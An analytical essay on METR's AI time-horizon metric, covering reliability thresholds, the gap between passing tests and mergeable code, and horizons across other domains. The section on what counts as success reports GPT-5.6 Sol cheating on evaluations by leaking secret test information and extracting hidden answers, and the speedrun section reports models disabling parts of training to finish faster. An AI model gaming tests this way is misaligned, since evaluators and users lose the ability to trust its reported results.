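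An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would therefore add a minute and a half to the maintainer's work and save the contractor about 24 minutes, even though its output is the same for both. This estimate leaves out the time spent writing prompts and assumes that reviewers catch every failure. Contractors probably catch fewer failures than maintainers do, since their scores agreed with one another much less than the maintainers' did.

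So for very short tasks, it's easy to explain how an AI can score well on a benchmark and still disappoint an expert. But the trial's tasks were mostly longer, and a few minutes of review is worth it for a chance to avoid two hours of work. Context must have made AI less useful to these developers, but the break-even calculation alone doesn't predict that they would lose time.

### How messy are METR's tasks?

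METR's test tasks are also tidier than real work. They are scored automatically, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks have a scarce resource that the agent could waste, and the environment usually stays the same until the agent acts.

To find out how much this matters, METR had two contractors and a researcher rate the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors. These include whether a newcomer would be fairly likely to make an irreversible mistake early on, whether the task requires real-time coordination, whether the agent has to seek out information it couldn't know in advance, and whether uncertainty about the scoring makes it hard to choose a course of action. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it.

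Agents did worse on messier tasks than expected from the tasks' length, and each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. But they improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. Success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between 2023 and 2025, and METR found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

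Writing in Transformer, Nathan Witkin focuses on the models' success rate rather than the trend. He points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result because METR itself regards messier tasks as closer to real work. He thinks the chart METR publicized instead provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

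Witkin is right that nobody would guess the 30% figure from the main chart. But the figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, because METR's messier tasks also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have a high messiness score. The figure may also exaggerate the penalty for messiness, since METR chose messiness factors it expected to give current models trouble. And it covers only models from early 2025 and before, so it is weak evidence of the level later models have reached.

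A natural reply to Witkin is that messy tasks delay AI progress but don't stop it. If agents start out worse at messy tasks than at tidy ones but improve equally fast at both, they will reach any given success rate later on the messy ones. Forecasters would then have to make their predicted dates later, but they could keep the trend.

This reply applies only to the degree of messiness that METR tested. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. The "messier half" is therefore messy only compared with the other tasks, and the similar trends are not direct evidence about projects with twice as many complications.

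Kwa and colleagues designed their checks to detect large differences in trend, and they cannot rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work AI would have to do to automate a software engineer's job. For moderately messy programming tasks, a delay is a better guess than slower progress. For a month-long project with colleagues, changing goals and serious consequences for mistakes, METR's messiness scores give little reason to prefer either explanation.

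### When code passes the tests and reviewers reject it

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) connects the two results more directly, because it gave an agent some of the tasks from the developer trial. METR took 15 issues from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a smaller project. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone in a basic scaffold, and METR graded its code with the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, which the agent could not see.

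The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of 19 percentage points either way. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge the code, meaning accept it, without substantial extra work. None of the 15 attempts met that standard. All of them had at least three of the five faults that METR looked for:

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
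|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in the core function, which the tests were supposed to check, faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. Only four attempts passed, so a single attempt changes the rates for passing code by 25 percentage points, and the exact figures mean little. But an agent could pass the tests and still leave work for the developer, because the tests checked none of the projects' other requirements.

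METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each attempt mergeable. The four attempts that passed the tests would need 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole task had taken, and at least 15 minutes each.

If these estimates are right, AI should save time. Repairing every attempt, including the failures, would take 42 minutes per task, compared with 78 minutes to do the work from scratch. In the trial, however, developers took longer with AI. METR calls its repair times very rough, and its researchers estimated them by comparing the agent's code with a finished human solution, which a developer in the middle of a task doesn't have. Developers also spend time writing prompts, waiting, and deciding whether to keep the AI's code. Fixing faults that tests miss can use up much of the time AI saves, but on METR's figures it would not make developers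 slower without these other demands on their time.

If a newcomer without the maintainers' context would have needed six times as long on these tasks, the average task would count as almost eight hours. A model with a one-hour horizon should then have passed the tests on only about 11% of them, again using the slope of 0.7. Using the maintainers' own times gives a prediction of 43%, much closer to the actual 38%. METR therefore concluded that the core of this work was no harder for the agent than METR's hour-long test tasks.

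That is surprising given the comparison of contractors and maintainers, but the tasks were different. Both projects discuss their work in public and document it well, and METR selected issues with good tests, starting with the shortest, so these issues were probably clearer than most. Missing context may have caused more problems in the parts of the work that the tests didn't cover, such as following the project's conventions.

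The August result calls for caution for other reasons too. The two projects have unusually strict standards, and METR made little effort to get the agent's best performance. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *METR Research Update*, wanted the experiment repeated with a newer model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted when it wrote code.

### Half of the passing patches

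In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison with more models, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by humans, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

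The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

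Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Other rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, even though they passed the tests. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality.

The maintainers were less harsh than METR's own researchers, who had found no attempt good enough in August. The SWE-bench issues were smaller, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 for the August tasks. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been one of the most common faults.

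METR converted both sets of results into time horizons:

| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are uncertain because SWE-bench issues cover a narrow range of lengths, which forced METR to extend its curves beyond the data, and because METR relied on the annotators' rough time estimates. But the direction is the same for every model, and METR considers the large gap between the two columns its most reliable finding about horizons. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, METR estimates the overstatement at about sevenfold.

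These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR thinks that better prompts could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. The maintainers also reviewed patches for old issues without the automatic checks they normally use, and they might have recognized some of the human patches.

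### How much of the conflict do these causes explain?

Multiplying the gaps together counts some of the same difficulties twice. If context shrinks a one-hour horizon by a factor of six and stricter grading by a factor of seven, multiplying them leaves less than a minute and a half. But SWE-bench's time estimates already assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code, and a patch that breaks a project's unwritten rules fails partly because the agent lacks context.

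Scoring is the best-supported explanation of the trial's result. On some of the trial's own tasks, the agent passed the tests nearly as often as its time horizon would predict, but none of its work could have been merged without changes. We would expect this if benchmarks overstate how useful AI is. It is also evidence against the idea that the developers could have saved a lot of time simply by handing their tasks to an agent. A more elaborate agent, or one told to write tests and documentation, might have done better, so the trial may still understate what early-2025 models could do in expert hands.

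The same tools could help other people more, because the trial's developers already worked fast on projects they knew well, which left AI less time to save. The most useful test of this idea would give newcomers and maintainers the same tasks, with and without AI, but METR has not run it. Until it does, any estimate of how much knowing a project matters depends on four timings and some comparisons within a small trial.

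The messiness of real work explains less of the developers' slowdown than it first seems to, at least for the tasks METR retested, because the agent handled the core of those tasks about as well as it handled METR's tidy benchmark tasks. Messiness matters more for forecasts about long projects, where the difficulties missing from the benchmark tasks are likely to accumulate.

Together, the three causes can account for most of the missing benefit. Explaining why the developers lost time also requires their over-optimism, which kept them using unhelpful tools. METR now thinks newer tools probably do speed developers up, which suggests that at least some of the obstacles were temporary.

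The effect on timelines depends mostly on whether the gap between passing tests and producing usable work stays the same size. A constant sevenfold gap in horizons would delay usable work by about 20 months if horizons double every seven months, or about 11 months if they double every four, but a widening gap would keep adding to the delay. In METR's SWE-bench data, the share of patches that maintainers would accept rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but this difference shrinks and becomes indistinguishable from zero when METR includes only the best model of each period. METR's estimates of the doubling times are also too noisy to show whether the gap is widening.

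## Which success rate should count?

METR's headline figures give the length of tasks that an AI model completes half the time, and few employers would keep a programmer whose work failed that often. A stricter standard gives much shorter horizons. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The Decoder described the 80% figure as about the same as that of older models.

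When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance", which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He also disagreed that Mythos Preview had broken the chart, since the model could still improve a lot on the same tasks when measured at 80% or 95% success.

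Marcus is right that an employer can't tell from a 50% horizon which tasks a model can do dependably. But a longer 50% horizon usually means fewer failures on shorter tasks. With the slope from the earlier worked example (β = 0.7), a model whose horizon grows from one hour to 12 goes from completing 50% of one-hour tasks to 92%.

### Why METR uses 50%

METR can measure the 50% horizon more precisely than the horizon at any other success rate. On the logistic curve that passes through both of Opus 4.5's measured horizons, an error of one percentage point in the success rate moves the 50% horizon by about 7% and the 80% horizon by about 11%. The curve is so flat at high success rates that the horizon for 98% success is more than three times the horizon for 99%.

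Faulty tasks also distort the results least at a 50% success rate. If one task in a hundred has a scorer that rejects correct answers, a model with a true success rate of 99% scores about 98%, so its measured failure rate is about twice the true one. The same fault lowers a 50% success rate by only half a point.

METR gives this sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would also require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Kwa and colleagues said they could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon. So Marcus may be right that models have room to improve at 95%, but METR's suite can't show how much of that improvement a new model has made.

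Even the 50% figure is only relatively precise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours.

### Has the 80% horizon grown as fast?

In METR's original data, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR still calls the two trends "very similar" and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar path. That expectation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it at 95% or 99%.

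The figures for newer models fit the claim less well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026, on TH1.1) | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

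The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from METR's report on the model, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The one for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's March 2026 research note. Over the year the table covers, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, doubling every 3.3 months, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, doubling every 5.4 months. The comparison is rough because the suite changed.

At least some of the widening probably comes from METR's logistic curve. The curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were now better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

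METR also tried giving all models the same slope, and this version predicted results on unseen task families better than any of the alternatives in the note. It implies horizons for Opus 4.6 of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about five. With a shared slope, that ratio is the same for every model, so the two horizons must grow at the same rate. This version's better predictions are therefore a reason to doubt that reliability on METR's tasks has fallen behind. A constant ratio of five would put the 80% horizon about 16 months behind the 50% horizon if horizons double every seven months, or about nine months behind if they double every four.

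Real work may follow a different trend. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The 80% figure is also ambiguous, as Jonas Moss describes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It could mean that the model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. Suppose a model's odds of success are four to one (80%) on the typical task, but eight times worse on half the tasks and eight times better on the other half. Its success rates are then 33% and 97%, which average 65%, so it needs shorter tasks to average 80%. At 50% the two meanings agree, because the same spread gives success rates of 11% and 89%, which also average 50%.

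Moss's claim of a tenfold error depends on the second meaning, since he thinks METR's 80% horizons roughly match the first. METR's note gives some reason to doubt an error that large. One of its alternative methods assumes no fixed shape for the curve and estimates the success rate directly from tasks of similar length, hard and easy together. This method gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, almost the same as the result from METR's usual method.

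### From 80% to 99%

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple rule for converting one success rate into another in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

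S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h·log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. The 99% horizon is 0.0145h.

We would expect this pattern if a task consisted of many steps, each with its own risk of failure, and the agent could not recover from a failed step. It would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't do two days' work as often. It would have to succeed on both days, and the chance of that is 25%.

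Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to Ord's rule, since its 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. The people METR timed did much better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which appears to be a slip), but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he noted that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce a similar pattern.

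The rule fits Opus 4.5 badly. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. For the 99% horizon, the rule predicts about four minutes (289 × 0.0145).

A logistic curve through both measured points gives a very different 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The odds of success are one to one at 289 minutes and four to one at 27 minutes, so making a task 10.7 times shorter multiplies the odds by four. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, which requires 3.3 such multiplications. The task must therefore be 10.7^3.3, or about 2,600, times shorter than 289 minutes.

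In four minutes a person might look something up and write a short function, but in seven seconds they can do little more than pick a file from a list. We can't tell from METR's data which figure is closer. Its only tasks in the range of a few seconds are the 66 single steps of SWAA. A model with a true success rate of 99% would fail fewer than one of these per run on average, so one ambiguous question could decide the result. These steps also differ in kind from longer tasks, so a failure on one may have little to do with why an agent fails after hours of work.

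Ord no longer assumes that an AI agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the half-life model that lets the risk rise or fall over time. In Hamilton's fits, every model's risk fell as tasks went on. The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as the logistic curve does, but its 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Ord thinks much useful work requires 99% reliability, and he concluded that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

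The risk of failure may not actually fall within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, with a constant risk of failure per minute within each group. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails most of the hard ones, so its successes are mostly on easy ones and the average risk appears to fall. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when METR's curves are shallow enough, they can't rule out a constant or even a rising risk within tasks. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, but Zhao's conclusions from them depend on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data.

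A fixed success rate may also be the wrong standard for comparing AI with people. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR probably underestimates progress towards human level by requiring the same success rate at every length, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's baseliners did fail more often on longer tasks, but their failure rate probably overstates how hard the tasks were, so matching it would be too easy a test. The post agrees that METR needs better human baselines.

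### When half the attempts are enough

A 50% success rate can be very useful if people can check the output cheaply, try again after a failure, and catch mistakes before they do harm. In an invented example, a task takes an engineer four hours at $100 an hour, so doing it by hand costs $400. Each attempt by an AI agent costs $60, which includes $10 to run the agent and $50 for the half hour the engineer spends instructing it and checking the result. If the engineer lets the agent try once and does the task by hand when it fails, the average cost is $60 + ½ × $400 = $260.

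Whether a second attempt is worthwhile depends on why the first one failed. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, a second attempt lowers the average cost to $190. But METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon suggest that attempts at the same task are not independent. Suppose the agent always completes a third of such tasks, never completes another third, and completes the rest half the time. The first attempt succeeds half the time. But the agent can never complete two thirds of the tasks it failed, so the second attempt succeeds only one time in six. It costs $60 and saves an average of $67. A third attempt would succeed one time in ten and cost more than it saved.

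| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | $400 |
| One attempt, then by hand if it fails | $260 |
| Up to two attempts with separate 50% chances | $190 |
| Up to two attempts when the agent tends to repeat its failures | $257 |
| One attempt that takes two hours to instruct and check | $410 |

An agent whose successes and failures both tend to repeat is more dependable than its 50% horizon suggests. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the horizon at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on four runs out of four is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the agent had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, independently on each run, it would need an 84% success rate per run to have that 50% chance, so the four-run horizon would be shorter than the 80% horizon. A user who has found a kind of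 task that the agent handles well can therefore expect it to keep succeeding more than half the time.

The calculation changes if the engineer misses some of the agent's mistakes. If one failure in ten gets through, 5% of tasks go out with a fault, and trying the agent once costs $240 plus 5% of the damage from a fault. Assuming the engineer makes no such mistakes when working by hand, doing the task by hand for $400 is cheaper once a fault costs more than $3,200. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, it would still be worth using until a fault cost about $30,000.

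Which success rate counts depends on the job. An engineer who asks an agent to speed up a program can time the new version and discard it if it is no faster, so an agent that succeeds half the time may save a lot of work. An agent that runs experiments for weeks without supervision needs to be much more reliable, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Forecasts about the full automation of AI research concern this kind of long, unsupervised work, and a 50% horizon alone is too generous for them.

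### What counts as a success?

All these calculations assume that METR can tell a success from a failure. That assumption became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

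The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a larger gap than between any model's 50% and 80% horizons in the earlier table. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the suite can measure.

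For someone deciding whether to delegate work, 11.3 hours is the most sensible of the three figures, because a program that passes its tests by stealing the answers is not useful. But this figure may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

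METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

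## Does the trend hold for other kinds of work?

AI has improved quickly at most kinds of work that researchers have tested, but its time horizons differ greatly between fields, and for some kinds of work a time horizon isn't a sensible measure. Besides the software tasks on METR's chart, researchers have tested AI on science questions, driving, office work and tasks that depend on judgment.

### Nine other benchmarks

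*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied METR's method to nine existing benchmarks, from maths contests to self-driving cars. METR timed no new baseliners. Thomas Kwa, the first-named author of the original horizon paper, timed himself on 28 competition maths problems and got 24 right. For programming puzzles, he used roughly how long they had taken him when he prepared for job interviews. On OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer from screenshots, METR used the length of human demonstrations and added an allowance for the 28% of tasks that people failed.

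Where METR had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, it fitted the usual logistic curve. Where it had only a model's overall score, it assumed the average slope from its own tasks, β = 0.6, and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. In an invented benchmark, half the tasks take a person five minutes and half take 20. A model that scores 70% has a horizon of about 29 minutes if β = 0.6, which is longer than any task in the benchmark, and 74 minutes if β = 0.3. METR warns that the shortcut can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the original horizons.

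The trend in software was fairly typical of intellectual work. On science questions, maths contests and programming, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Agents' horizons for operating computers were about 50 times shorter, as measured on OSWorld and on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, but they grew at a similar rate. METR put the lag at about two years. That fits a doubling time of four months, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months. Mouse errors may explain part of the lag, because OSWorld's creators found them in more than 75% of the 550 failures they examined. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's structure as text.

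Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR counted an hour's drive as a success if the driver never had to take over, and it calculated the horizon from the average distance between takeovers. Drivers may use the software mainly where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20-month figure may therefore be weak evidence about self-driving cars in general.

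METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), but that would not mean the model can do 17 hours of work.

To check whether irrelevant footage was the reason, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't require more steps than questions about short ones.

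METR therefore left out any benchmark on which β was below 0.25 for more than half the models. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. Even a benchmark that meets this criterion can become unsuitable as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time people needed seemed to predict failure well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

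### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

Most jobs have little in common with the tasks in these benchmarks. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more of the economy by starting from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do.

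The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and collected one or two concrete examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the job then estimated how long the task would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The data cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, with more than 60,000 ratings.

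The models' answers scored 7 or higher in 60% of cases and 9, meaning better than an average worker's, in 27%. Task length made surprisingly little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a model's success rate from 60% to about 53%. At METR's average slope, a drop of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of length, the same increase would reduce it to 17%.

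Mertens and colleagues compare a steep curve to a crashing wave. As models improve, they quickly go from failing almost all tasks of a given length to completing almost all of them, so workers have little warning. They compare a flat curve to a rising tide, because models improve gradually at short and long tasks alike. In their data, newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length.

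A curve this flat makes a horizon almost useless. Converted to METR's units, the slope is about 0.08 per doubling, a third of the minimum METR considered necessary for a meaningful horizon. With time in minutes, the curve for all models combined gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds, neither of which would help an employer decide what to delegate.

Mertens and colleagues nevertheless calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, but they distrust the measure because it depends so heavily on the slope of the curve. When the curve is nearly flat, a tiny improvement in success rates greatly changes the task length at which it crosses 50%. The result is therefore weaker support for METR's recent trend than it appears.

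Their figures imply that the logarithm of the odds of success rose by roughly 0.36 a year. On a curve with METR's slope, that improvement would double the horizon only about every 20 months. Agreement between the two doubling times is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving equally fast at both kinds of work.

Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continued at that pace, models would produce minimally acceptable answers to most of the tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

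### Why was length so unimportant?

Errors in the workers' time estimates could make the curve look flatter than it is. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as the one they found in METR's data. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks also made little difference.

They think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, whereas many office tasks have several acceptable ones. That may be part of it. Subject matter alone can't be the reason, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in their data was 0.29, hardly steeper than the average.

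The format of the survey seems at least as likely an explanation. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt and told the models to answer in no more than 700 words. The computing and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average. If 700 words can complete a 20-hour task, people probably spend many of those hours finding information and trying things out, and the models already had the information in the prompt. The raters also judged the answers by reading them and didn't have to use them. METR's maintainers found faults in code that had passed its tests, and a reader might miss similar faults in a business plan.

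The survey is good evidence that AI is getting better at producing acceptable text across a wide range of jobs. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can take on a whole project, which involves opening files, using software and talking to colleagues.

### Work that needs judgment

Mertens and colleagues relied on human judgment to grade the answers. In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that require judgment from the models. One was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. Another was to score philosophical arguments. Both resemble parts of AI research that no test suite can grade, such as deciding what is worth measuring and whether an argument is good.

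According to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article, METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But in the same summary, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

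Either way, the models improved at this task over the year. But two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said much more work is needed to understand them fully.

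### What does a research improvement cost?

METR has also tried measuring open-ended research in dollars, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find cheap, easy improvements quickly and then get stuck, so they achieve more than people below that budget and less above it.

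METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 82 steps since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate how much work each step took. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

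Six AI models then worked on the contest by themselves, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and other costs. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

At $2,500 per 1%, people would gain about 1.3% for $3,300, so a model with a $3,300 horizon has gained about 1.3% by the time it has spent that much. People would gain about 4% for the full $10,000, far more than any of the models did. METR estimated the total human effort in the contest at $250,000, so the models' contribution looks very small by comparison.

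The horizons depend on a rough estimate of the human cost. If the true cost of a 1% gain were $5,000, the models would remain competitive at larger budgets. METR also started the agents from code that people had already optimized heavily. If human gains had become more expensive by then, comparing the agents with the average human cost over the whole contest would make them look worse than they were.

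The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he described most as adjustments to parameters. He called one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one". The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

METR did not test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the dollar figures may already be out of date. It also tested only agents working alone. A researcher who uses an agent for the cheap improvements and spends the rest of the budget on human work might do better than an agent or a human alone, but METR's developer trial is a reason not to assume this.

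### Is checkability the cause?

The usual explanation for AI's uneven progress is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated attempts more likely. This works well if a program can check the answer within seconds. If it takes a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, developers get one rating a year, and even then they may disagree on the rating.

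Results from 2025 fit this explanation. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning, and that the gains are striking where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25% in October.

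Ease of checking also affects what researchers can measure, because tasks that a program can grade are easier both to train on and to turn into benchmarks. In its study of nine benchmarks, METR acknowledged that being easy to grade makes benchmarks easier for AI than real work in the same field, and that people may build benchmarks mainly for fields where they expect progress soon. We therefore have the most data on the work where reinforcement learning should help most.

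But checkability can't be the whole explanation. The speedrun has a very clear score, the training time, yet the agents achieved little. Contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. An agent can use a clear score to see whether an idea worked, but it still has to come up with the idea, and each test costs money. Computer use is also fairly easy to check, but agents struggle with it, apparently in part because they perceive the screen poorly. And in the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the models improved quickly on work that only people could grade.

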